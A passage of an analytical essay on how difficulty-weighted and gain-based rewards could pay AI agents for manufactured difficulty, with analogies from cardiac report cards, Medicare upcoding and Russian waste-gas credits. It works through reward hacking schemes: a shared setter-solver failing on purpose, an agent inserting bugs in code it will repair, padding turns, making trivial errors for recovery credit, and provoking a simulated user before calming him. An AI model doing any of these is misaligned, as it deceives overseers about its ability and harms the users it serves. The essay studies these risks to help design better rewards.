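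The formula measures how much the solver's answers agree, not whether they are correct. If the solver gives the same wrong answer nine times out of ten, the question is very hard for it, yet the setter earns only 0.2. A badly worded question with two equally plausible readings could earn the full 1. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* similarly objects that the reward captures only how confused the solver is. A confusing question doesn't necessarily teach the solver to use tools, which is the skill its designers wanted.

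*Beyond Uncertainty* changes the setter's reward to:

$$r(q) = \alpha\, r_{\text{unc}}(q) + \beta\, r_{\text{dis}}(q) - r_{\text{rep}}(q)$$

The first term rewards uncertainty, the second rewards disagreement between several versions of the solver, and the third penalises repetition. Without such a penalty, a setter could keep asking one kind of question that scores well. It is less clear that the disagreement term guards against bad wording, since solvers could also disagree about an ambiguous question.

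*Absolute Zero* (2025) uses one model as both setter and solver. The setter proposes a coding task, which the environment checks and turns into a problem with a known answer. The solver earns a reward for being correct, so agreeing with its own earlier answers is not enough. The setter earns a reward for "learnability", meaning that the task is challenging but within the solver's reach.

A simple reward of this kind would pay the setter the solver's failure rate, but nothing if the solver failed every attempt. Suppose the solver makes eight attempts, each with a chance *s* of success. The setter's expected reward is then:

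$$(1-s) - (1-s)^8$$

This peaks when *s* is about 26%, so it favors harder problems than R-Zero's formula does. The setter could easily reach that rate with a program that runs through a long, pointless calculation and ends in one of four equally likely values, since a solver that guessed would be right 25% of the time. The environment could confirm the answer by running the program, but the solver would learn very little from the task. This is a weakness of the simple formula, but *Absolute Zero* does not report it.

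### Bugs that a model inserts and repairs

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes the case closest to the cleaning robot. In its method, SSR, a single language model inserts bugs into software and repairs them. As setter, the model receives a working codebase and produces a bug, along with the files needed to demonstrate it. The training system runs the code to check that the bug is present and reproducible. If it is, the same model, now the solver, receives different instructions and tries to repair the bug. The tests that came with the bug determine whether the repair works.

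The setter's reward combines the result of this check with the solver's results, while the solver's reward depends on the tests. The check rules out imaginary bugs but can't show that a bug resembles the mistakes programmers make, so a setter might still find bugs that are hard to repair but useless as practice.

Other methods give the solver less influence over the problems it gets. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) describes earlier systems that altered code automatically or trained a model to insert bugs, without using the solver's own training experience. It presents this as a drawback, because such systems cannot adapt to what the solver needs to learn. But if the solver has no influence on which bugs it gets, it also cannot gain by making them harder.

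SSR trains a model both to insert bugs and to repair them, the two skills it would need to create work for itself. However, the model is rewarded for inserting a bug only when instructed to, and a programmer who asks for a new feature gives no such instruction. Developers could test whether the habit carries over to ordinary programming by counting the bugs a model leaves in code that it expects to repair later. *SWE-growth* (2026), another method that trains models on inserted bugs, warns that automated bug injection could be misused to introduce defects. It recommends using the method only in authorised, isolated environments.

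### Could the solver gain by failing?

A solver that fails more often can make the setter's problems look more valuable. If the same model plays both roles, it might seem to benefit from its own failures.

Suppose the solver earns 1 for each right answer, and the most common answer is always the right one. The table adds its average reward to the setter's reward, first with the simple failure-rate formula and then with R-Zero's:

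| Solver's success rate | Sum with failure-rate formula | Sum with R-Zero's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.50 |

Under the failure-rate formula, every point the solver loses goes to the setter, so the sum of their rewards stays the same. Under R-Zero's formula, the setter gains two points for each point the solver loses, so a model that could answer every question would raise the sum by getting half of them wrong. A developer who gave both rewards equal weight and credited their sum to every answer would train the model to give wrong answers. The failure-rate formula would have the same effect if the setter's reward had more weight than the solver's.

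R-Zero avoids this by separating the setter from the solver and training each while the other is frozen. The solver's failures raise the setter's reward only while the solver is frozen, so they cannot change the solver. When the solver trains, its failures earn no reward for either role.

*Absolute Zero* and SSR have no such separation, because both roles share one set of weights. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes *Absolute Zero*'s updates as joint, rewarding both task quality and solution accuracy. The incentive to answer wrongly on purpose depends on which text each reward applies to. If the setter's reward changes only the probability of writing the problem, and the solver's reward changes only the probability of writing the answer, a deliberately wrong answer earns no reward. The setter's reward then works like a per-turn reward for self-correction.

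When the setter and solver share weights, training the model to write difficult problems may still make it worse or better at solving them, just as training a model to correct programs can damage its ability to write them. But no update reinforces a change because it makes the solver fail. Sharing weights may also make the setter unusually good at predicting which wording will mislead the solver, which would let it manufacture difficulty without the solver's help.

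In SSR, a failed repair can also become a new problem, called a higher-order bug, which the model attempts to repair in a different context. Suppose the model gets eight attempts at each bug, earns one point for each successful repair, and can succeed every time. Succeeding in all eight attempts earns 8 points. If the model fails once on purpose and then repairs the resulting bug in all eight new attempts, it earns 7 + 8 = 15 points.

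A developer who counted successful repairs would therefore rate the saboteur higher, but one who looked at the success rate would rate it lower, because that rate would fall from 1 to 15/16. Neither measure affects training if each attempt receives credit only for its own result. The failed attempt then receives less reward than a successful one, even though it leads to eight more chances to succeed.

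Developers could test whether a shared model has learned to fail on purpose by training one model as both setter and solver, training two others in separate roles, and comparing the solvers on problems from an outside source. If the shared model does as well as the separate solver on outside problems but worse on problems it wrote itself, it might be failing deliberately, or the setter might just have become better at finding its weaknesses. Giving both solvers the shared model's problems would help to distinguish these explanations.

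### Weights based on the model's own failures

GRPO-LEAD and *Harder Is Better* work without a problem setter, but they also give a question more weight when the model does badly on it. Whether the model can gain by failing a question to increase its weight depends on how the training update uses that weight.

Let *s* be the model's success rate on a question, and let the weight be its failure rate, 1 − *s*. The weighted score is *s*(1 − *s*), which is highest at a success rate of 50%. If an update took into account how the model's behaviour affects both factors, it would follow the slope of the whole product:

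$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\big[s(1-s)\big] = (1-2s)\,\frac{ds}{d\theta}$$

In this formula, *θ* stands for the model's weights. Once the model got more than half of its answers right, the factor 1 − 2*s* would be negative, and training would push its success rate back down.

Reinforcement learning systems usually compute the weight from finished attempts and treat it as a constant in the update. The slope is then:

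$$(1-s)\,\frac{ds}{d\theta}$$

The factor 1 − *s* is never negative, so the update always favours right answers. In effect, the training maximises *s* − *s*²/2, which keeps rising until the model gets everything right:

| Success rate | Weighted score, *s*(1 − *s*) | What training maximises, *s* − *s*²/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.495 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.5 |

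The weighted score falls as the model improves, so it is a poor basis for choosing between checkpoints.

The system estimates the failure rate from a group of answers, so each answer slightly affects the weight applied to the whole group. Suppose the model answers a question eight times, and three of the first seven answers are right. A right eighth answer makes the failure rate 50% and earns 0.5, while a wrong one earns 0 but raises the weight for the others. As long as each answer earns only its own weighted reward, a wrong answer never earns more than a right one.

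The incentive returns if the system adds up the group's weighted rewards and credits the total to every answer. Suppose the first seven of eight answers are right. If the eighth is also right, the failure rate is zero and the group earns nothing. If the eighth is wrong, the failure rate rises to 1/8, so the seven right answers earn 7 × 1/8 = 0.875, and the wrong answer gets credit for that total too.

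An agent that does several tasks in one episode can also gain by failing an early one. Suppose the first of two tasks is worth 1 point, and the second is worth 1 point if the agent succeeded at the first and 3 if it failed. Two successes earn 2 points, while a failure followed by a success earns 3. If the reward applies to the whole trajectory, training would credit those 3 points to the failure as well as the success. Setting the second task's weight from attempts made before the episode would prevent this.

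## What hospitals, insurers and chemical plants did under adjusted payments

Regulators adjusted scores and payments for difficulty long before anyone trained language models, and they often let the people they were scoring influence the adjustment. Heart surgeons and health insurers supplied the records used to rate how ill their patients were. Hospitals got credit for treating complications they had caused, whether or not anyone intended it. Chemical plants in Russia reported far more waste gas once they could earn more by destroying it. These cases, unlike firefighter arson, involve an explicit formula, and most have figures showing how much distortion the adjustment caused.

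### Changing the record: heart surgeons

Since 1989, the New York State Department of Health has published death rates after coronary bypass surgery for each hospital and surgeon. To adjust for risk, it divides the observed rate by the rate expected from the patients' recorded risk factors, then multiplies the result by the statewide rate. The hospitals themselves report the risk factors.

Hannan, Kilburn and colleagues (1994), in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State*, reported a large improvement:

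| | 1989 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed death rate | 3.52% | 2.78% |
| Expected death rate | 2.62% | 3.54% |
| Risk-adjusted death rate | 4.17% | 2.45% |

The adjusted rate fell by about two fifths. If the expected rate had stayed at 2.62%, the adjusted rate would have fallen by only 21%, as the observed rate did. The rest of the improvement came from a rise in the expected rate, because patients were recorded as sicker.

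Between 1989 and 1991, the share of patients with recorded chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4%, and the share with heart failure rose from 1.7% to 7.6%. Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, doubted that patients had changed so much so quickly. They estimated that the increase in recorded risk factors accounted for 41% of the fall in the adjusted death rate.

The main reply is that the earlier records were incomplete. Before the state published adjusted rates, hospitals had little reason to note every patient's lung disease, so the later figures may be more accurate. If so, the surgeons did not exaggerate, but part of the improvement is still an artefact. The risk factors missing from the 1989 records would have made that year's expected death rate too low and its adjusted rate too high.

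However, fewer patients did die, and better notes cannot explain that. Mark Chassin, a former state health commissioner, credits hospitals that used the data to improve their surgery programmes. California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE* describes a study of patients aged 65 and over, covering the years up to 1992, which found that New York's results improved significantly faster than the national average.

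Surgeons could also have lowered their death rates by turning away the sickest patients, and the National Bureau of Economic Research digest *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* describes evidence that they did. After report cards appeared, sicker heart patients got less surgery of all kinds and had more heart failure and repeat heart attacks, while healthier patients got more bypass operations with no measurable benefit. A perfect adjustment would have removed the reason to avoid sick patients, so surgeons may not have trusted the formula to give them enough credit for hard cases.

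The New York figures show a change in what was recorded, but they cannot show how much of it was deliberate. None of this suggests that surgeons made patients sicker.

### Changing the record: Medicare Advantage

Medicare, the US public insurer for people who are over 65 or disabled, pays private insurers to cover those who choose a Medicare Advantage plan. It pays more for members with higher risk scores, which depend partly on the diagnoses that the insurer submits. Medicare pays roughly what it expects such a member to cost and the insurer gains if it spends less, so the insurer's margin works like a residual score. An extra diagnosis raises the payment but adds nothing to the insurer's costs if nobody treats the condition.

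Traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors for each service, whatever the diagnosis, so they have less reason to list every condition. But simply comparing risk scores between traditional Medicare and private plans would not show how much private insurers inflate theirs, because different kinds of people choose private plans.

Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, avoided this problem by averaging the scores of everyone in an area, whichever kind of Medicare they had. Switching insurers doesn't change people's health, so it shouldn't change the area's average. But the average rose as private plans gained members, and neither declining health nor regional differences explained the rise. Geruso and Layton concluded that a person's risk score is 6% to 16% higher in a private plan than it would be in traditional Medicare. At that rate, a ten-point increase in private plans' market share raises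 the area's average score by 0.6% to 1.6%.

Scores rose more where insurers and doctors had closer ties. NBER's *Upcoding*, a digest of the same research, gives the 16% figure for plans owned by physicians. Insurers want more diagnoses but depend on doctors to record them, and doctors who own the plan share in the extra payment.

In its latest report, *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, estimates that risk scores in private plans were about 14% higher in 2024 than those of similar people in traditional Medicare, and will be about 10% higher in 2026. The law requires Medicare to cut private plans' scores by at least 5.9%, which leaves them about 4% too high. MedPAC expects this to cost $22 billion in 2026, or more than $600 per member. It attributes a larger overpayment, $57 billion, to the kind of people who join private plans,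 because their risk scores tend to overstate what they would cost even without extra coding.

A uniform percentage cut cannot correct for differences in coding between insurers. A plan that coded as traditional Medicare does would lose 5.9%, while one that coded 20% higher would still gain about 13%. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans whose extra coding was smaller than the cut, and eight insurers coded more than 20% above traditional Medicare on average. A plan that codes as traditional Medicare does can offer its members fewer benefits because of the cut, which gives it another reason to add diagnoses.

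Medicare has had more success by changing the risk model. From 2024 to 2026, it phased in a new version that changed which diagnosis codes count. MedPAC estimates that the new model reduced the coding gap by 2.9 percentage points in each of those years. Frankel and Kartik similarly advise cutting the weight most for the features that are easiest to manipulate.

The size of the gap is in dispute. Becker's *7 Medicare Advantage numbers to know in 2026* (2026) cites an analysis that found a gap of about 2% for 2022, compared with MedPAC's earlier estimate of 10%. Leaders of the Medicare agency contributed to the analysis. MedPAC (2026) decides which people are similar by adjusting for age, sex, eligibility for Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) and whether they live in an institution. Insurers can hardly manipulate this information, but it leaves out much of what makes one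 75-year-old sicker than another.

A higher score also does not prove that a diagnosis is false. MedPAC lists both fraud and more thorough record-keeping as causes, and says the available data often cannot separate them. Audits can, at least for the cases they examine. Health Care Uncovered's *Government Watchdog Agency Finds that Every High-Risk Acute Stroke Diagnosis* reports on a federal audit of 97 members for whom insurers had submitted a diagnosis of acute stroke. The medical records supported none of the diagnoses. Many of these members had suffered a stroke in the past, which generally does not raise the payment. The auditors estimated that such errors cost $462 million in 2021. However, the audit looked at high-risk diagnoses, so its failure rate is weak evidence about diagnoses in general.

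In September 2026, federal auditors also accused two plans, run by Humana and UnitedHealthcare, of often exaggerating how ill their members were. *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) puts the overpayments at almost $180 million over two years.

Insurers can find extra diagnoses by searching patients' files, a practice called chart review. KIOS's *Medicare Advantage insurers face new curbs on overcharges in Trump plan* (2026) reports that the health system Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million over allegations that it had added about half a million diagnoses to patients' charts between 2009 and 2018. Kaiser admitted no wrongdoing. In January 2026 the government proposed restricting chart reviews, though Richard Kronick, a former federal health policy researcher, suspected insurers would eventually find a way around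 the restriction.

### Credit for unintended harm: hospital complications

A hospital can benefit from harming patients even if its staff record everything honestly and never think about the score. This can happen when a regulator estimates expected deaths from the diagnoses on patients' discharge records. Without dates, a record does not show whether a patient arrived with kidney failure or developed it after an operation. If the regulator's model treats every diagnosis as present on arrival, a complication the hospital caused raises its expected deaths.

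Suppose two hospitals each operate on 1,000 patients who arrive with a 2% risk of dying. One causes no kidney failure, and the other causes it in 100 patients, of whom 15 die. The model expects 20% of patients with kidney failure to die, because it learned from people who were already seriously ill when they arrived. The figures are invented:

| | Careful hospital | Careless hospital |
|---|---|---|
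| Deaths | 20 | 33 |
| Expected deaths, counting all diagnoses | 20 | 38 |
| Ratio | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Expected deaths, counting only what patients arrived with | 20 | 20 |
| Ratio | 1.00 | 1.65 |

The careless hospital has 13 more deaths, but post-treatment bias gives it the better rating until the regulator stops adjusting for complications the hospital caused.

US hospitals attach a present-on-admission marker to most diagnoses. Coders enter Y if the patient had the condition on admission and N if it developed later. They enter U if the notes are too poor to decide, and W if a doctor cannot tell. Medicare has required the marker since October 2007. A year later, it stopped paying extra for certain complications, such as severe bedsores, that arose in hospital.

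California collected similar information earlier, so researchers could rate the same hospitals with and without it. Glance, Dick and colleagues (2006), in *Accuracy of Hospital Report Cards Based on Administrative Data*, found that ratings made without it put many hospitals in the wrong category. The change in ratings is evidence that the old method gave hospitals credit for complications, but not that any hospital caused complications to get that credit.

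Because the hospital fills in the marker, it also has a new way to change the record. Medicare's payment rule treats W as if the patient had arrived with the condition and U as if he had not. A hospital therefore gains by writing better notes, which is useful, but it can also gain by calling a doubtful case undeterminable or by marking a complication that arose in its care as Y. An auditor can check the marker against the patient's notes, but the hospital writes those too.

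Even when hospitals record the present-on-admission marker honestly, its cutoff can come too late to separate harm they caused from conditions patients arrived with. The official rules count a condition as present on admission if it developed in the emergency department before a doctor formally admitted the patient. They also count an infection from a previous stay if it brings the patient back. The same hospital may have caused the condition in either case, just as a dispute agent may have caused a returning customer's annoyance last time.

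### Producing more of the problem: waste gas

The gas HFC-23 is a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Factories that make sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), an insulating gas for electrical equipment, release some of it as waste. Both gases warm the climate so strongly that destroying them was very lucrative under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. A tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a plant could earn one tradable credit for each of those 11,700 tonnes. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, put the price of a credit in mid-2011 at over 10 euros, so destroying one tonne of HFC-23 brought in at least 117,000 euros, far more than it cost.

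The number of credits is also a residual, calculated by subtracting the emissions that remain from the emissions expected without the project. If expected emissions rise with the amount of waste a plant generates, the plant can earn more credits by generating more waste and burning it.

Two Russian sites ran three such projects. Two of the projects began under rules with safeguards against this, but dropped them in June 2011, retroactive to January 2010. Kollmuss and colleagues report that waste generation of both gases rose abruptly from the second quarter of 2011, above what the plants' history or their own projections had suggested. The third project never had safeguards, and its waste also rose well above historical levels. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that waste SF6 at that plant reached 16.9% of useful output,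 up from 2% before the plant could earn credits.

Most of the increase came from more waste per tonne of product, so higher demand for the plants' products cannot explain it. Kollmuss and colleagues estimate that the plants received 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66% to 79% of all the credits they earned while no safeguards applied. This is the strongest of the four cases because the same plants operated with and without the safeguards, and their waste changed when the rule changed.

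Some of the extra waste may have existed only on paper. The monitoring reports sometimes showed a plant burning more HFC-23 than it had generated, and from 2012 one project stopped reporting how much it generated. The third project's developers drew it up in 2011 and 2012 but claimed credits back to 2008, so its figures for the early years supported a claim that nobody had made during those years. Two projects first reported that their sites had already been destroying some HFC-23, then revised their documents to say the sites had destroyed none. A different auditing firm confirmed each version.

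Kollmuss told the BBC that the researchers could not prove fraud. In the BBC's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*, Michael Yulkin of Russia's Environmental Investment Centre replied that auditors had validated all the projects and everything had followed the rules. Both may be right, because the rules rewarded extra waste once the safeguards were gone.

Plants in developing countries earned similar credits under a separate scheme, the Clean Development Mechanism. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that they produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. The later rules capped the credits using each plant's record from before the scheme. They multiplied its highest refrigerant output by its lowest ratio of waste to product or by 3%, whichever was lower. But the scheme became public in 2003, and the record ran until the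 end of 2004. Earlier research by Michael Wara suggests that plants increased their waste in the interval to raise the cap.

Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, argue that this did little damage overall. They studied 12 projects, 11 in China and one in Mexico. They expected refrigerant production to grow while the caps stayed fixed, so plants eventually had to destroy a lot of gas without receiving credits. Munnings and colleagues estimate that these uncredited reductions nearly cancelled out the undeserved credits. Their result depends on how much waste the plants would have produced without the scheme, which nobody could observe. They also note that average waste per tonne of product fell from 3.2% in 2002, before the owners knew about the scheme, to 2.83% in 2012, the opposite of what happened in Russia. A conservative baseline can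 therefore limit the total harm even if some plants respond to the incentive.

### What carries over to AI agents

The chemical plants could generate a tonne of gas and burn it at little cost and without hurting anyone nearby. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) explains that the damage to the climate came later, when buyers used the credits instead of cutting their own emissions. If a surgeon made patients sicker, some would die, and every death would count against the surgeon's score. Professional norms and the fear of prosecution would also deter the surgeon. No one has measured which of these matters most, so surgeons' restraint is a poor guide to what an agent would do without norms or legal liability.

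Many tasks for AI agents are more like destroying waste gas than performing surgery. A coding agent can break a test and repair it within seconds, and a successful repair leaves no trace in the finished program. An agent that writes its own case notes can also make its cases look harder, as an insurer can when it submits its own diagnoses.

Liability does not transfer well to agents, because fining the company that runs an agent changes the agent's policy only if the company then changes the reward or the training. Even for insurers, the threat of liability may be weak. If the allegations against Kaiser were correct, it paid back about 56% of some $1 billion in improper payments, more than seven years after the last of the diagnoses. A training penalty could be much faster and larger, but it would still depend on someone detecting the conduct.

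Training a model not to harm the people it deals with is roughly comparable to teaching doctors professional norms. But doctors don't get their norms from the report card, whereas a developer may train the same network both to show restraint and to pursue the score. If the score rewards provoking customers, further training on it tends to weaken that restraint.

The plants' managers could also read the new rule and respond within months. An AI agent that learns only from rewards cannot do that, but one that can work out how its score is calculated might.

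Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country had to cancel one of its own emission allowances for every credit it issued. Germany and Poland needed their allowances to meet demanding targets, so they checked projects carefully. Kollmuss and colleagues' ratings imply that 97% of Germany's credits and 70% of Poland's were sound. Oversight was weaker in Russia and Ukraine, which had allowances to spare, and over 80% of their credits raised serious doubts. A developer that advertises its agent's difficulty-adjusted score and also rates the difficulty is in a similar position to Russia, because it loses nothing by inflating the rating and its agent looks better.

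## Difficulty measures in evaluations of AI agents

A developer can rate the difficulty of an agent's task before the agent starts, or work it out afterwards from what happened during the run. An agent can rarely influence a rating made in advance, but a rating based on the run depends partly on how the agent behaved.

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* sorts measures in a similar way, by whether the information comes before, during or after an attempt at the task. It counts human completion times as information from after an attempt, because someone has to do the task first. For manufactured difficulty, it matters only whether the agent being scored made the attempt.

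### Measures fixed before the run

The time that people need for a task is a common measure of its difficulty, and an agent cannot change times that were recorded beforehand. But human effort is an unreliable guide to what is hard for machines. Bercovich (2026), who has been a reviewer for the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, writes in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* that language models can cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds, which would take a person days, but can be stopped completely by an interactive text menu that people find easy. Terminal-Bench's latest rubric starts from what a human expert would find hard, and Bercovich recommends also running several models on each task.

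Difficulty estimated from other agents' results reflects what is hard for machines. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* fits the logistic formula for capability and difficulty to 415,470 outcomes on 17 benchmarks. An agent could influence such an estimate only if its own attempts were in the data, and it would have to fail a task now to get more credit for the same task later. If 80 agents each tried the task once, one deliberate failure would raise the failure rate by only 1.25 percentage points.

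New tasks have no results yet, so the same paper also predicts difficulty from a task's description. A language model reasons about the task, and other models measure how predictable each word of that reasoning is. The best predictor combines these measurements with other features of the text. Its rank correlation with measured difficulty is 0.399 if it has seen tasks from the same benchmark and 0.225 if it has not. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect ordering, and 0 would be no better than guessing. If difficulties follow a bell curve, the predictor would pick the harder of two tasks about 64% of the time in the first case and 58% in the second.

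An agent can influence this prediction only if it writes the description itself. But the prediction is rough, so a score that adjusted for it would leave most of the real differences in difficulty uncorrected, and agents could still score better by avoiding hard cases.

Some benchmark designers set the difficulty themselves. *MobilePA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on phone tasks, gives tool use 50% of the overall score, memory and skills 20% each, and delegation to other agents 10%. Its designers based these weights partly on how difficult they judged each kind of task to be. *Orak* (2025) weights four parts of the courtroom video game Ace Attorney from 1 to 4. An agent that drags out a part loses points, because 30% of the score depends on finishing in few steps. *EntWorld* (2026) calculates the difficulty of business-software tasks from their structure, including the complexity of the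 database query each task requires.

*A Matter of TASTE* (2026) measures a task's difficulty by the length of a reference list of actions that solves it. Agents were 13 to 20 percentage points less accurate on long tasks than on short ones, so length is related to difficulty. The paper also measures length from real runs, using the shortest successful run by any agent. If one agent pads its run with pointless actions, this minimum stays the same as long as another agent has solved the task in fewer actions.

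### Turns and errors

An agent has much more influence over measures taken from its own run:

| Measure | What the agent could do to raise it |
|---|---|
| Number of turns | Split one action into several, or check things that need no checking |
| Errors recovered from | Make a mistake that is easy to fix |
| The user's frustration | Stall or reply curtly |
| A language model's rating of the transcript | Make the case sound complicated |

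*Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) treats the number of turns as a sign of how complex a task is, since agents finish easier tasks sooner. But the number also depends on the agent. *AgentCompass* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took considerably more steps than other models on software-engineering benchmarks, while Claude Opus 4.8 typically took fewer. A score that treated steps as difficulty would have rated the same tasks as harder when Gemini attempted them. *AgentCompass* reports steps separately from accuracy, so the models gained nothing by taking more steps, and the comparison does not test whether agents would prolong their runs for a higher score.

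Credit for recovering from errors has a similar weakness. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) defines error recovery as the probability that an agent eventually succeeds, given that at least one of its earlier actions produced an error. This measure is useful for diagnosing small models, which often repeat a failed tool call, but it would be easy to inflate if used as a score. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, makes an error in 20 and still completes 8 of those, for a recovery rate of 40%. If it also makes trivial errors in 30 other tasks that it can easily complete, and fixes them all, its recovery rate rises to 38 out of 50, or 76%, even though it completes no additional tasks.

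A benchmark can prevent manufactured difficulty by choosing the errors that agents must recover from. According to *SecondChance* (2026), most recovery benchmarks inject an error, for example by making a function unavailable. *SecondChance* uses errors that agents really made, but it restores the same saved state for every agent it tests, so no agent can choose an easy mistake to recover from.

### Agents that recover well

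Developers have good reasons to train agents to recover from errors. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) trained a model on 8,577 examples of such recoveries by agents using a computer. On tasks that started without errors, the share that the model completed at least once in three attempts rose from 9.2% to 24.5%. Training on ordinary successful runs of the same workflows helped much less.

Recovery can also improve when nobody trains for it specifically. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final result. They collected 191 partial transcripts containing failed tool calls, about half from each version, and had both versions take the next action in each transcript. The trained version corrected the call 41.4% of the time and the untrained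 version 27.2%.

The better an agent is at recovering from errors, the less it risks by making one for credit. Suppose a score counts a task completed after an error *w* times as much as one completed without an error. An agent that would otherwise be certain to complete the task raises its expected score by making an error if its chance of recovering is greater than 1/*w*. This means *w* must be above about 3.7 for the untrained model, which has a 27.2% chance of recovering, and above about 2.4 for the trained model, which has a 41.4% chance. Tripling the credit for recovered tasks would therefore reward only the trained model for making errors.

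These thresholds are rough. They would be higher if they accounted for agents that correct a tool call but still fail the task. But each model had only one action to correct the call, and nobody chose the errors to be easy to fix. An agent that picked its own mistakes could probably recover from far more than 41.4% of them.

Training did not make the models better at every step. Zhu, Jin and colleagues could grade individual actions in two environments: a programming task and FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid safely. In a sample of situations, the trained model had the better next action only 46.8% of the time in programming and 42.8% in FrozenLake. Immediately after an error, it had the better action 67.3% of the time in programming and 65.7% in FrozenLake.

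On single steps, the trained model does better than the untrained one on hard cases but not on easy ones. An agent with this pattern gains the most from manufactured difficulty under a residual score. The contrast between hard and easy cases is weaker over whole tasks, because with enough turns the trained model also did better from a clean start.

The reward gave no credit for errors, so nothing here suggests that the models made them on purpose. But the reward also did not penalise errors that the model later repaired. In programming, the quality of single steps fell during training while the final results improved. After training, a smaller model with a quarter of the usual turns solved 29.2% of the programming tasks in at least one of eight attempts, down from 34.0% before training. With all its turns, it solved 59.0%, up from 48.3%. A score that gave credit for long runs or repaired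 errors could overrate such a model even if the model had never trained on that score.

### Rewards for improving a user's mood

To train a model to comfort people, some developers have a second language model play an upset user and report that user's mood. A reward based on the change in mood is a gain score. Whether the model can earn a higher reward by upsetting the user first depends on the baseline and on which replies are credited with the change.

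*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 2,222 scenarios in which a model talks with a simulated user. Each user has a value from 0 to 100 for negative emotion and another for the relationship with the model. The score compares the values at the end of the conversation with starting values fixed in advance. No change scores 0, a realistic good outcome scores 1 and a clear failure scores −1. The model cannot change these starting values, so upsetting the user doesn't raise its score unless the user also ends up happier than he otherwise would have. Some scenarios open with a scripted mistake by the model.

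During training, each turn also earns a reward:

$$r = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{-\Delta a}{100} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\Delta t}{100}$$

Here Δ*a* is the change in negative emotion during the turn, and Δ*t* is the change in the relationship. The sum of these rewards over a conversation depends only on the first and last states, as it does for potential-based rewards without discounting. Zhu, Huang and colleagues then subtract the conversation's average reward from each turn's reward and multiply the result by 15.

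Suppose two versions of a model both lower a user's negative emotion from 75 to 35 in two replies, without changing the relationship:

| | Emotion after first reply | Emotion after second reply | Extra credit, first reply | Extra credit, second reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calms the user steadily | 55 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Provokes the user, then calms him | 85 | 35 | −2.25 | +2.25 |

Both versions get the same credit for the final outcome. The extra credit makes the provoking reply less likely and the calming reply after it more likely. But if a developer rewarded improvements and ignored setbacks, the steady version would earn 0.20 before scaling and the provoking version 0.25. If both replies got credit for that total, training would favour provocation.

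With per-turn rewards, a model with 8 billion parameters improved from −22.4 to +22.4 on a scale from −100 to 100, but it reached only −4.9 when rewarded only for the final outcome. The main text of *EIBench* does not report a test of whether trained models lower the user's mood early on. The simulator records the mood after every reply, so researchers could easily test this by comparing the user's mood after the model's first reply, before and after training.

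Other rewards avoid the problem by not measuring change. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for the simulated user's final mood. Making the user angrier early on only makes a good final mood harder to reach. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) samples several replies to the same message and compares the emotion each produces. All the replies start from the same mood, so a bad mood does not favour any of them.

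*Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (Jain, Pitsko and colleagues, 2025) uses something closer to a difficulty weight in a system built for simulated users. An ordinary recommender, trained to keep users engaged, chooses videos until a user has been unhappy for about three days. A reinforcement learning agent then takes over. While the user is stressed or disappointed, the agent's reward gives extra weight to changes linked to better moods. The agent could gain from a relapse if the reward for each recovery is larger than the deduction for each setback, although it does not cause the first bad spell.

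The system also infers stress from behaviour, such as scrolling a lot while watching little. An agent could therefore raise the recorded difficulty by showing videos that users scroll past, even if the users felt no more stressed.

### Ratings of the transcript

A company could also have a language model rate each case's complexity from its transcript, then give its support agent more credit for settling the complex ones. The agent could raise the rating by asking unnecessary questions, bringing up policies that don't apply or telling the customer that the problem is unusual. It could do this without angering the customer, and the transcript would seem to show a patient agent working through a complicated case. We can't tell from research benchmarks how many companies score their support agents this way.

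Experiments with a related kind of reward suggest that agents would find such wording. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a counsellor's replies, using a reward from a second model that predicted which replies psychologists would prefer. The reward kept rising, but performance on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. Replies that opened with "Okay" went from almost none to about 60% of the total.

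In another version of the training, a language model looked for habits of this kind and penalised them. It found 20 habits, and over 90% of the replies from the model trained without penalties showed at least one. The reward in that training measured the quality of a reply, not the difficulty of a case, so the result is only indirect evidence about difficulty ratings. But an agent could exploit a difficulty rating in a similar way, because some wording would raise the rating regardless of how hard the case really was.

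### What surveys of reward hacking document

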